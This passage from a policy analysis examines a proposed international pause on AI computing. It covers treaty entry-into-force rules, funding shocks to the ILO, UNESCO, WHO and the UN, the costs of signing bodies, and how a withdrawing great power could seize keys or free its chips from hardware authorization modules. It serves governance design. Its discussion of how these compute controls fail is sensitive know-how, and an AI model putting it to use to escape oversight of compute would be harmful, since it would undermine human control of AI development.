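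According to The Strategist, China insisted on including India, Israel and Pakistan, Russia would not join without China, and Britain also wanted the entry-into-force rule. *Options to facilitate CTBT Entry into Force* (Johnson, 2018) names Russia, Britain, Pakistan and Egypt as the rule's loudest supporters. Their support is understandable, since a country that gives up testing wants its rivals to do the same. The foreword to Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009) adds that negotiators believed they could not get the treaty without such terms.

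India proposed instead that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty enter into force after any 65 ratifications, a rule borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The ratification dates in the CTBTO's annual report suggest that the treaty would then have entered into force in 2001. Inspectors still could not have visited China's test site at Lop Nur unless China had ratified, but they could have inspected member countries.

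The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 158 votes to three, and India tested nuclear weapons within two years. The Strategist article, whose author predicted the tests in 1996, blames them on the pressure put on India. That may be part of the explanation, but India also had a new government that wanted the bomb and a hostile neighbor that was close to having one.

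The rule also gave countries a reason to wait for each other. Johnson found that China was waiting for the United States, India for both, and Pakistan for India. Officials in Beijing told Johnson in 2012 that they had considered ratifying first to encourage the US Senate, which had voted the treaty down in 1999. They decided against it because they expected Washington to accept the concession and give nothing in return. If a pause treaty named both the United States and China, each could wait for the other.

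If a treaty takes effect only when countries with a set share of emissions have ratified it, large emitters can hold a veto even though the treaty names none of them. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by industrialized countries that had produced at least 55 percent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States had produced about 36 percent and Russia about 17 percent. After the United States refused to ratify, the remaining countries had 64 percent, and without Russia they would have had only 47. Russia did not ratify until late 2004, after winning European support for its entry into the World Trade Organization.

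With computing power, the vetoes would be even harder to avoid. If 72 percent of it is in the United States and 10 percent in China, any threshold above 28 percent lets the United States block the treaty, and any above 90 percent lets China block it too. A treaty that took effect only once it could deliver Buterin's minimum cut of 90 percent would therefore give the United States a veto and very nearly give China one, even if its text named neither.

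A coalition could avoid part of this problem by starting different obligations at different times. Chip tracking, modules in new chips and the signing bodies could begin once a modest number of countries had ratified. The duty to switch off chips would begin only when members' share of computing power was large enough for their chosen aim. Test-ban supporters did something similar without planning to when they built the monitoring network while the treaty was stalled. Johnson goes further and suggests that the countries that have ratified agree to apply the whole treaty provisionally among themselves.

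Members would have to get these rules right at the start. The Strategist warns that if governments reopened the test ban treaty to change its entry-into-force rule, many existing members might not sign again. MIRI's draft treaty would also be hard to correct, because a single member could block any amendment to its main text. A majority of the council could still adjust the technical limits.

The members would also need to decide what happens if a large country leaves after the pause has begun. Under the general law of treaties, an agreement does not lapse just because its membership falls below the number it needed to enter into force. Unless the treaty provided otherwise, the remaining members would still have to keep their chips switched off after the United States left.

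## What happened to international organizations the United States left or stopped funding

Countries that pause without the United States would also have to keep the signing bodies running without American money. International organizations are funded by assessed contributions, the dues each member owes under a fixed scale, and by voluntary gifts. The United States usually pays the most, and since 1977 it has left several organizations or stopped paying them. The main ones all survived but had to cut planned work. A signing body would have much less work it could cut, because it must issue a signature every week.

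### The International Labour Organization, 1977 to 1980

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, writes standards for working conditions. Employers and unions vote in it alongside governments. In November 1975 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger gave the two years' notice that the ILO's constitution required before a member could leave. He complained that governments controlled many of the employer and worker delegates, and that the ILO condemned some countries without investigating them while ignoring abuses elsewhere. Its annual conference had condemned Israel in 1974 without an expert inquiry and admitted the Palestine Liberation Organization as an observer in 1975.

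The notice was meant to put pressure on the ILO. President Jimmy Carter's *International Labor Organization Statement by the President* (1977) quotes Kissinger's letter as saying that "the U.S. does not desire to leave the ILO." But the pressure achieved little before the notice ran out. In June 1977 the conference voted on a rule, inspired by the United States, to screen out political resolutions. The vote was 134 in favor and two against, but the rule failed because 219 delegates abstained. Carter ended American membership that November.

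The United States had paid 25 percent of the International Labour Organization's (ILO) budget, and its exit left the ILO $42.3 million short of the $169 million it had planned to spend in 1978 and 1979. Beigbeder (1979), in *The United States’ Withdrawal from the International Labor Organization*, reports that the ILO cut $36.6 million from its spending and asked other members for the remaining $5.7 million. By June 1978, thirty members had promised about $6.7 million, or about a sixth of the lost American money, including $1 million each from Iraq and Japan.

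The ILO abolished 110 posts out of about 2,600. It stopped publishing a respected series on labor legislation, dropped nearly all its training publications, and postponed a meeting of its African advisory committee until 1980. A fall in the dollar made things worse, because the ILO set its budget in dollars but had many costs in Swiss francs. It needed another $22.5 million to maintain the budget's real value.

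The United States rejoined the International Labor Organization (ILO) in February 1980, after 27 months. In *International Labor Organization Statement on the U.S. Decision To Rejoin the Organization* (1980), President Carter credited members with making employer and worker delegates more independent, investigating abuses in several countries, including the Soviet Union, and reducing the role of politics. Carter had an interest in presenting the exit as a success, but the AFL-CIO, the American union federation that had pushed hardest to leave, also supported rejoining. By 1984 the United States was again paying 25 percent of the ILO's budget, according to *Sustaining Improved U.S. Participation in the International Labor Organization Requires New Approaches* (1984), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

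### UNESCO's three exits

The United States has left UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, twice and is due to leave again on December 31, 2026. The Reagan administration left at the end of 1984 after giving a year's notice. It complained of political bias, bad management, and plans for the world's news media that it considered a threat to press freedom. The United States had paid 25 percent of UNESCO's budget, and the loss rose to about 30 percent when Britain and Singapore left a year later. Britain returned in 1997 and the United States in 2003, after President George W. Bush said UNESCO had been reformed.

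UNESCO lost its American funding without notice in October 2011, when it admitted Palestine as a member. American laws from the 1990s forbid the government to fund a UN agency that does so. The United States remained a member but stopped paying its dues, which were 22 percent of the total, or roughly $80 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service. UNESCO adopted a budget of $653 million for 2014 and 2015 but planned to spend only $507 million, or 22 percent less.

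By 2017 the United States owed UNESCO more than $550 million, and State Department officials suggested that the growing debt was one reason to leave. It left at the end of 2018. UNESCO members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021 without the United States. It rejoined in July 2023, partly because the Biden administration worried that China was shaping international standards for AI while the United States was away.

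The second Trump administration gave notice again in July 2025 that the United States would leave UNESCO, which now depends less on American money. *Here we go again*, from the University of California research institute IGCC, reports that Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, said the American contribution had fallen to 8 percent of the overall budget. That budget includes voluntary gifts from governments and private donors, while the earlier 22 percent was a share of dues alone, so the improvement is smaller than the two numbers suggest.

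### The World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the case most like a signing body, because it cannot postpone its response to a disease outbreak. Its constitution has no exit clause, but when the United States joined in 1948 it reserved the right to leave with a year's notice, provided it paid its dues for the current year. President Trump first gave notice in July 2020, and President Biden canceled it in January 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025. The United States left a year later without paying about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025.

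The United States had owed 22 percent of WHO's dues, and its voluntary contributions were much larger. WHO cut its planned base budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, or 21 percent, according to WHO's *Programme budget 2026–2027* (2025), a paper for its African region. The total budget, which also includes emergency appeals and polio work, fell about 9 percent, from $6.8 billion for the previous two years, according to eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*, to $6.2 billion, according to Health Policy Watch's *Nations approve WHO membership fee increase as US exit squeezes budget*.

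WHO had 9.4 percent fewer staff by December 2025 and expected to lose nearly a quarter by mid-2026, according to Health Policy Watch's *Operational risks amidst WHO cuts*. Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site that cites Reuters and a South Korean newspaper, puts the loss at 2,371 of 9,401 jobs and reports that WHO merged 76 headquarters departments into 34. Member states warned at the World Health Assembly in May 2026 that WHO was becoming less able to respond to emergencies.

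Other members of the World Health Organization (WHO) paid more. In 2022 they had agreed to raise their dues in steps until these covered half of the core budget, because WHO depended too heavily on a few donors. In May 2025 they approved a 20 percent increase, worth about $90 million a year. That replaced roughly two-thirds of the American dues, which had been about $130 million a year, but none of the American gifts. WHO was still $1.7 billion short of its new budget. By February 2026 it had raised about 85 percent of the budget, leaving a gap of about $630 million. UN News (2026) reported that WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the organization would have been "in a far worse situation" without the higher dues.

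China now pays the most dues to WHO, but its voluntary donations remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). In May 2025 Vice Premier Liu Guozhong promised WHO $500 million over five years. Newtalk, a Taiwanese outlet, reported 17 months later that there was no record of any payment. It may be biased against Beijing, which keeps Taiwan out of WHO. Even if China paid in full, $100 million a year would be less than the lost American dues.

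Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would also leave WHO. It owed less than 1 percent of the dues, so its exit had little effect on WHO's budget, but other governments could see that a US withdrawal might lead allies to leave as well.

### The 2026 withdrawals and the UN's unpaid dues

On January 7, 2026, Trump ordered the government to stop participating in and funding 66 organizations, 31 of them UN bodies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). They included UN Women and the UN climate convention. But the administration had already stopped taking part in many of the organizations, and much of the funding had ended the year before, according to *Opting Out*, from the Washington research institute CSIS.

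The Center for Global Development found that the United States budgeted $4.0 billion in core funding for 74 international organizations in fiscal year 2024. For 2026, the administration requested $1.0 billion for 25 organizations.

The United States is still a member of the UN but no longer pays its dues regularly. Its share is 22 percent of the UN's regular budget and 26.15 percent of the peacekeeping budget, although Congress capped U.S. peacekeeping payments at 25 percent in 1994. On April 30, 2026, the United States owed $2.04 billion in unpaid dues for the regular budget and $2.25 billion for peacekeeping, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026).

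In September the United States paid $725 million toward the UN's regular budget and $102 million toward peacekeeping. That was enough to keep its vote in the General Assembly, which a country can lose if it owes more than two years' dues, according to Arab News' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026) reports that at the end of September it still owed $1.31 billion for the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping. Its total debt had fallen only from $4.28 billion to $4.26 billion, because its peacekeeping debt had grown by nearly as much as it paid.

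Late payments nearly stopped the UN's work. At the start of July, its finance chief, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said, "We don't have cash beyond August," according to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026). He planned to delay other payments so that the September meeting of world leaders could go ahead. China was also behind on its payments and owed about $430 million for the year.

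One of the UN's own rules made the shortage worse by requiring it to credit any unspent part of its budget to its members, even when it had spent less only because some of them had not paid. The General Assembly changed the rule on June 30, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026). The change kept more money in the UN's accounts but gave the UN no way to make members pay.

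The UN also cut its regular budget for 2026 to $3.45 billion, about 7 percent less than the year before, and abolished some 2,900 posts, according to *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026). The Congressional Research Service puts the reduction at 15 percent, which seems to be the cut Secretary-General António Guterres proposed rather than the one members approved. Guterres asked for a slightly smaller budget for 2027, but warned that "efficiency alone cannot compensate for an unstable financial foundation" (Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026)).

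The ILO is again short of U.S. money, although the United States is still a member. Members owe it more than 260 million Swiss francs, about a third of two years' dues, and the United States owes 173 million of that, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters.

### Notice, other donors and reserves

| Organization | Warning before payments stopped | American share of dues | What the organization cut | What the United States did next |
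|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO, 1977 | Two years | 25% | 22% of planned spending | Rejoined after 27 months |
| UNESCO, 2011 | None | 22% | 22% of its 2014–15 budget | Left in 2018, rejoined in 2023 |
| WHO, 2025 | Almost none | 22% | 21% of its planned base budget, nearly a quarter of its staff | Left in January 2026 |
| UN regular budget, 2025–26 | None | 22% | About 7% of its budget, 2,900 posts | Paid $725 million in September 2026 |

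At the ILO and UNESCO, the cuts were about as large as the American share of the dues. WHO's cut looks similar, but WHO also lost large American gifts and was short of money from other donors. Other members helped in each case, but they replaced far less than the United States had paid.

The ILO had two years' notice that the United States would leave and still cut about the same share of its spending as UNESCO, which had no warning. WHO's notice period helped its finances even less, because the United States stopped paying before the period ended. Notice does give an organization time to decide what to cut, and it sometimes gives the departing country time to change its mind, as the United States did with WHO in 2021.

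If an American president gave notice of withdrawal on a random day of a four-year term, a one-year notice period would run past the next inauguration a quarter of the time, and a two-year period half the time. Trump gave notice to the WHO at the start of his second term, so neither period would have lasted until the next inauguration. A two-year period would also be as long as the longest soft pause, and a government that thought it was losing an AI race would be unlikely to wait that long.

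Spreading the costs among more payers helped more. WHO had started raising its dues before the United States gave notice that it would leave, and UNESCO found other donors after the United States left in 2018. Both changes took years. A signing body would need many payers from its first day, because it could lose a great power at any time.

Reserves would help too, as the UN's shortage shows. Before the September payment, Ronny Patz, an expert on UN finances at the German research institute IDOS, said it would get the UN through the year, but with "zero reserves." Without it, he thought the UN might have trouble paying salaries for two or three months (The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*).

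An exit can also lead other members to leave. In the 1990s Canada, the United States and Australia all left UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, after reaching similar conclusions about its work, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Should Not Rejoin the United Nations Industrial Development Organization*. But when the United States left the ILO, the Western countries that some people had expected to follow stayed and pressed it to return. For a pause, losing more members could matter more than losing money. If the Netherlands left, the organization overseeing the pause could easily replace its dues, but the coalition could not replace the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML.

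### Who gained influence

The evidence is mixed on whether a rival takes over after the United States withdraws, as American critics of withdrawal often warn will happen. Beigbeder, writing less than a year after the United States left the ILO, found no sign that the Soviet Union had gained undue influence there. At WHO, China has put forward a candidate for director-general, but its low voluntary contributions suggest that it does not want to pay as much for influence as the United States has.

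UNESCO offers better evidence that influence shifted to the remaining members. They went on making decisions while the United States was outside, including one on AI ethics, and American officials later decided that their absence had been a mistake. The remaining members gained influence by taking part in these decisions, whether or not they paid more. Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* predicts that the United States will lose influence again after the coming exit, since it will miss further discussions of AI in education.

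A signing body would make fewer decisions, but each would matter more. If the United States left and China stayed, China would help choose the officials who decided when to stop chips, which would give American leaders another reason to distrust every decision the body made. Chinese leaders would likewise distrust the body if China left, because they already suspect that Western plans for a pause aim to hold China back.

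### When withholding money wins concessions

The United States has won concessions from international organizations several times, usually by making specific demands and offering to pay if they were met. In 1985 Congress passed the Kassebaum Amendment, which limited American payments unless large contributors got more say over budgets. The following year, GAO calculated that the amendment would reduce payments to the UN and six specialized agencies. In December 1986 the General Assembly agreed to seek consensus on the UN budget, which gave the United States something close to a veto.

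In the late 1990s the United States again owed large debts and risked losing its vote. Under the Helms-Biden agreement, Congress offered to pay in return for reforms. The agreement led to a cut in the American share of the regular budget from 25 to 22 percent.

The current administration has tried something similar. In April 2026 it reportedly told other members that it would pay a "significant" part of its dues if Guterres changed the UN's pension system and cut more of its senior posts. In October Guterres proposed abolishing some high-level posts and downgrading 14 senior positions. American pressure may have influenced the proposal, but he had begun a broad reform program more than a year before the offer.

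Brett Schaefer (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, supports this approach but told a House subcommittee that the administration's implementation had been "irregular, tardy, and incomplete". Organizations have little reason to make concessions if they cannot tell which changes would bring the money back.

Leaving or withholding money has worked less well when the United States wanted members to reverse a decision they cared about. It withheld more than half a billion dollars from UNESCO over Palestine's membership, but Palestine is still a member. The ILO did change, but mostly after the United States had left. In June 1978 a resolution condemning Israel failed at the ILO's conference, the first time in years that this had happened in a UN agency. Beigbeder thought the American exit had played a part, but found that it had no visible effect on other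 UN organizations.

The United States might promise a signing body its overdue payments in return for an exemption for military chips, or for more American officials on the committee that decided when to pause. Other members might be tempted to agree because they would want the money and American participation. But an exemption could defeat the purpose of the pause, whereas the UN could still do its work after slightly reducing the American share of its budget.

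### What a signing body might cost

Nobody has published a budget for a signing body, so any cost estimate is a rough guess. The organization that monitors nuclear tests costs about $139 million a year and runs a worldwide network of stations. A signing body would not need such a network if it only had to protect its keys, decide whether to sign, and send out signatures.

If each of the three bodies in Buterin's scheme had 200 employees who cost $250,000 a year, its staff would cost $50 million a year. Each body might spend another $30 million on three secure sites in different countries and $20 million on audits, legal work and security tests. That would bring the total to $100 million a year for each body, or $300 million for all three.

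WHO bases its members' dues on the UN's scale, according to its *Assessed contributions* (2025), and signing bodies could do the same. The United States would then owe 22 percent of the dues, China 20 percent, Japan 6.9 percent and India 1.1 percent. The table assumes that all other UN members belong and that the remaining members cover the share of any country that leaves.

| Who leaves | Yearly dues lost | Rise in other members' dues | Japan's yearly dues | India's yearly dues |
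|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | None | $20.7 million | $3.3 million |
| United States | $66 million | 28% | $26.5 million | $4.2 million |
| China | $60 million | 25% | $25.9 million | $4.1 million |
| Both | $126 million | 72% | $35.7 million | $5.7 million |

These are small sums for governments. At the 2025 price, $66 million would buy about 2,100 H100s, far fewer than a leading data center uses. Even if the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and Canada alone paid for all three bodies, the cost would be about 0.001 percent of their combined GDP.

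The estimate could easily be too low, because the signing bodies might cost ten times as much if they also had to inspect data centers around the world. The United States would then withhold $660 million a year, close to the $767 million it owes toward the UN's regular budget for 2026. Its exit could cause the kind of shortage the UN had that summer. Members could limit this risk by giving inspections to a separate organization, so that a shortage of inspectors would not threaten the signatures.

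### Why a signing body cannot simply shrink

The ILO could postpone a meeting for two years, but a signing body could not postpone a signature for two weeks. Under Buterin's rule, AI chips everywhere would stop if any of the three bodies failed to sign. The bodies would therefore have to be extremely reliable for as long as they wanted the chips to run. If each body fails to sign by accident in a fraction *p* of weeks, independently of the others, the chance of at least one accidental stop in five years is

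1 − (1 − *p*)⁷⁸⁰,

because three bodies would each have to sign 260 times. If each missed one week in 1,000, the chance would be 54 percent. If each missed one in 10,000, it would still be about 7.5 percent. A body that had just lost a quarter of its staff, as WHO did, could hardly expect to meet the stricter standard.

A shortage of money would be most dangerous before a pause, when the bodies would have to keep issuing signatures, and after it, when they would have to resume. They would issue none during a complete stop, so a body's bankruptcy would not by itself restart the chips. But it could keep the chips off after members had agreed to end the pause, and members might abandon the scheme rather than wait for the body to recover.

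Countries would also have to trust the bodies. Suppose one was about to run out of money while the United States owed it a year's dues and wanted its signature to keep American chips running. If the body signed, China might suspect that it had done so to get paid. If it refused, the United States could call the refusal retaliation for the debt. The UN can tolerate such suspicions because a late or disputed decision rarely stops its members' most valuable equipment.

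Higher dues alone would not solve this, since payments can arrive too late. The ILO took about seven months to collect promises for a small part of its shortfall, and 64 of the UN's 193 members still had not paid in full by mid-August 2026. Members that pay on time also grow resentful. India, which had paid in February, complained in October about "unacceptably high" levels of unpaid dues, according to The New Indian Express's *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026).

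Members could instead pay in advance. At $300 million a year, a reserve of $600 million would run all three bodies for two years without any dues. A $7.5 billion endowment that earned 4 percent a year after inflation could fund them indefinitely. The smaller reserve would be enough for a soft pause if the bodies kept it intact until the pause. The United States took more than two years to rejoin even the ILO, its quickest return, so the reserve would have to last without American help.

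A levy on new chips could build the reserve. At roughly $13 per H100-equivalent, it would raise $300 million from Nvidia's 2026 output of about 23 million H100-equivalents. Governments would find the levy harder to withhold than dues if foundries in countries that stayed in the coalition collected it. But the income would stop if a pause also halted chip deliveries, and until then the levy would give the signing bodies a financial interest in more sales of the chips they might have to switch off.

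Where members kept the money would also matter. The United States can freeze dollar accounts and punish foreign banks that help people it has sanctioned, including officials of the International Criminal Court. Members would therefore need reserves in several currencies, held in countries willing to resist American pressure, with enough of the money also outside China's reach.

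## What withdrawal would do to chips already under authorization

A great power that withdrew would keep its data centers, full of chips containing the module, even if the signing bodies had enough money to keep operating without it. The remaining members' options for dealing with those chips depend on how the signatures work and on who makes new chips.

### The steps of an exit

In an orderly exit, a member would first give notice. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months, whereas Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four. Finke worries that members may need to leave quickly if an outsider starts catching up. Developers have built a leading data center in about four months, so a country that had to wait longer could lose its lead. But a longer notice period gives the remaining members more time to prepare.

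Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no outsider could build frontier AI. Under treaty law, a country usually cannot leave an agreement that has no exit clause. But where members cannot switch off each other's chips, Finke expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations. Russia suspended its participation in New START, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States, without formally withdrawing. Members can make good use of a notice period only if the departing state gives them one.

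A state that withdraws can also send the inspectors home and stop paying its dues, though reserves could cover the dues for a time. In a monitored data center, an operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats this as the last resort against a violation, but after withdrawal the state would control that switch. The remaining members would still have satellites and spies, and would know where the declared chips had been. But satellites may miss sites below about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s.

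The keys should be safer, as long as no signing body is in the leaving state's territory. If one is, the government could seize its key and stop AI chips everywhere by refusing to sign. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a worse case, in which a country first frees its own chips and then disables everyone else's by withholding its approval. One remedy is to let a majority of signers extend an existing permission. In Buterin's scheme, two signatures out of three would then keep the chips running. A single seized key could no longer stop them, but two bodies instead of one would have to refuse to sign to cause a pause.

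A state that leaves can order chipmakers on its own soil to omit the module, but the remaining members can stop their own companies from supplying that state. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could halt the production of new AI chips if necessary. Against a state that has left, this would work only if enough of the main suppliers were located elsewhere. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests spreading the supply chain so that no country or bloc could make chips alone.

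The leaving state also physically holds the installed chips. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a country that openly broke its commitments could put thousands of experts to work on them and might be able to apply what they learned to all its chips. Ansari is more skeptical about physical attacks on that scale, and thinks it is enough if tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. The risk of leaving such evidence could deter a member from cheating in secret, but a country that has openly left has no need to conceal tampering.

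Members should therefore expect that a government with the chips and enough time will free them from outside control. Nobody can say how long this would take, because the hardware does not exist yet. For a great power, it seems safer to assume months than years, especially since it could start the work before withdrawing.

After that, members can influence the leaving state's computing power only by withholding new chips. If members control chipmaking, the state's computing power stops growing and shrinks as its chips wear out. If the state can make its own chips in large numbers, the scheme limits it for months at most.

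### One signature for every chip, or one for each country

Under Buterin's scheme, a country that left before a pause could stop paying for the signing bodies and keep using their signatures, so it would not need to remove the authorization requirement from its chips right away. The same signatures work on every device, so members could not stop the leaving state's chips without stopping their own. They also could not keep the signatures from it, because each one would have to reach data centers in every member country every week, and anyone who received it could pass it on.

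Buterin chose common signatures because an all-or-nothing signal would make exemptions difficult. A legal shutdown could easily end up exempting armed forces, he argues in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025), a translation of the essay that proposed the soft pause. Common signatures also protect members from one another. China could join without fearing that Western officials would switch off Chinese data centers during a Taiwan crisis, and the United States would have the same protection if China gained influence over a signing body.

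The drawback of this protection is that there is no separate penalty for leaving. Members could respond only by starting a pause for everyone. If China left, the location estimate implies that they would have to switch off nine units of their own computing power for each Chinese unit they stopped. If the United States left, they would give up only about 0.4 units for each American one, so the threat would be more believable against the United States, which has more chips. In both cases, the threat would work only until the leaving state had freed its chips from authorization.

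If signatures were separate for each country, members could stop signing for a state that withdrew and keep their own chips running. Scher and colleagues mention two ways to get this power that are not in their draft. New chips could require continuing approval from several countries, or the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten found some kind of kill switch in four of the eight proposals for AI agreements they compared.

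| Design | Who could stop a leaving state's chips | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Common signatures | Any signing body, but only by stopping everyone's | One stolen key stops every chip |
| Separate signatures for each country | The remaining signers | They could use the power in an unrelated dispute |
| License valid if any one major state signs | Nobody, if the leaving state is a signer | A signer can exempt itself |
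| Mutual US-China kill switches | The other country, permanently | A false alarm could destroy a country's AI industry |

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes the third design as protection against abuse. Chips would stop only if all the major states refused to authorize them. But a great power with its own key could authorize its own chips after withdrawing, so the design would not hold it to a pause.

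Separate signatures would be much better for punishing an exit, but they would make a great power less willing to join. A government that did join would also have a strong reason to immediately start working on a way around the module, in case its rivals used their power over its chips. Common signatures seem the better choice for getting both the United States and China to sign. Separate ones make more sense for countries that could not bypass the module quickly or make new chips.

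### Article XV of MIRI's draft

Article XV of Scher and colleagues' draft agreement is meant to make withdrawal safe for the countries that remain. The agreement has no end date, but a member may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The United States relied on the same wording when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists or hostile states. Each government judges for itself whether events are extraordinary, so this condition does little to prevent an exit.

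During its 12 months' notice, a withdrawing state must, under supervision, remove from its territory every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment, and place them under control approved by the executive council. Otherwise it must make them permanently unusable. The aim is to certify that the state will be unable to train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. Scher and colleagues say this requirement goes beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties.

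If a state that has left tries to build superintelligence, members could also act against it as they could against any other outsider, up to destroying its chips by force. The draft calls such cyber and military operations Protective Actions.

According to MIRI's *Summary*, the council acts by unanimous consensus, and a departing United States or China would still be a member during its notice year. Unless the council excluded it from the vote, that country could veto a short-notice inspection of its own sites or a proposed destination for its chips.

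### Whether a nuclear-armed state would comply

To comply, the United States would have to give up about 36 million H100-equivalents, assuming 72 percent of the world's estimated 50 million at the end of 2026 are located there. Doing so within a year would mean giving up about 100,000 a day. At the 2025 price of an H100, they would be worth more than $1.1 trillion, although newer chips provide the same computing power for less. China would have to give up about 5 million, as well as the factory equipment it has spent years trying to acquire.

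A country that left under Article XV and complied with its terms would also be worse off than if it had stayed, because it would lose nearly all of its chips. Members may keep using theirs for permitted work in monitored data centers. A government that wanted to build more powerful AI would have no reason to leave on those terms, so it would either stay or leave and keep its chips.

Members would then have to decide whether to use force. The draft's examples of military action are the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities, and neither country had nuclear weapons. Sanctions alone might not be enough either, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge in the case of North Korea.

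Under the draft, members also agree not to retaliate against justified Protective Actions, but a state that had left would no longer be bound by that promise, and a nuclear-armed one could strike back. Members might still attack if they were certain that the alternative was extinction, but the leaving government would probably doubt their certainty. Either great power would be very unlikely to comply with Article XV against its wishes. The article could work better against a smaller state, and a year's notice from any country would at least give the others time to prepare.

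Finally, Scher and colleagues suggest keeping important data centers in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy the chips if their owner's government left the agreement. This is the only one of their suggestions that would keep the chips out of the leaving state's physical possession. The United States already plans to have some of its companies' computing power abroad, as in Abu Dhabi, but persuading it to do the same with military computers or most of its frontier research would be much harder.

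### An American exit and a Chinese exit

The effect of an exit depends on whether a pause has already begun. Suppose members plan a two-year pause with common signatures, and a great power ignores any notice period and needs six months after leaving to free its chips. Suppose also that China is six months behind the United States and that all the countries still in the agreement stop completely. The gap between the two countries is today's, although the hardware could not be in general use before the 2030s.

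If the United States left a year before the pause, its chips would keep running on the common signatures. It would have freed them from the module by month six, so American developers would carry on when the pause began. Members could instead start the pause on the day of the exit, while the module still controlled American chips. That would stop American development for about six months, but a government that expected this response would try to free its chips before announcing its exit.

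If the United States left three months into the pause, its chips would already be off and would stay off until month nine. After that, it would have almost all the AI computing power running in the world. The other members could keep their own chips off for another 15 months, but American developers would advance at their usual speed if they received new chips. If Taiwan, South Korea and the other suppliers cut the United States off completely, better algorithms alone would give it about six and a half months of progress in those 15 months.

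China could also leave a year before the pause and have its chips free when the pause began. The delay would then be the same as if China had never joined.

A Chinese exit three months into the pause would do much less damage. China could immediately order chips without the module, but they take three or four months to make. By month nine, Huawei would have made only about 200,000 H100-equivalents of these chips, at the rate Epoch AI projects for 2028 with Chinese memory. China would free the far larger number of chips already installed from authorization that same month. Chinese developers would catch up with the Americans in month 15 if they had a normal supply of new chips, or in month 23 if they had none.

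The table shows how far each exit would leave the most advanced AI behind where it would have been without a pause.

| Exit | Delay if the leaving state gets new chips as usual | Delay if it gets none during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| United States, a year before the pause | None | 14 months |
| United States, three months into the pause | 9 months | 17.5 months |
| China, a year before the pause | 6 months | 20 months |
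| China, three months into the pause | 15 months | 23.5 months |

The last column is a best case, as in the earlier estimates for countries that never joined. If freeing the installed chips took three months instead of six, an American exit during the pause would leave a delay of only six months with a normal chip supply and about 16 months with no supply.
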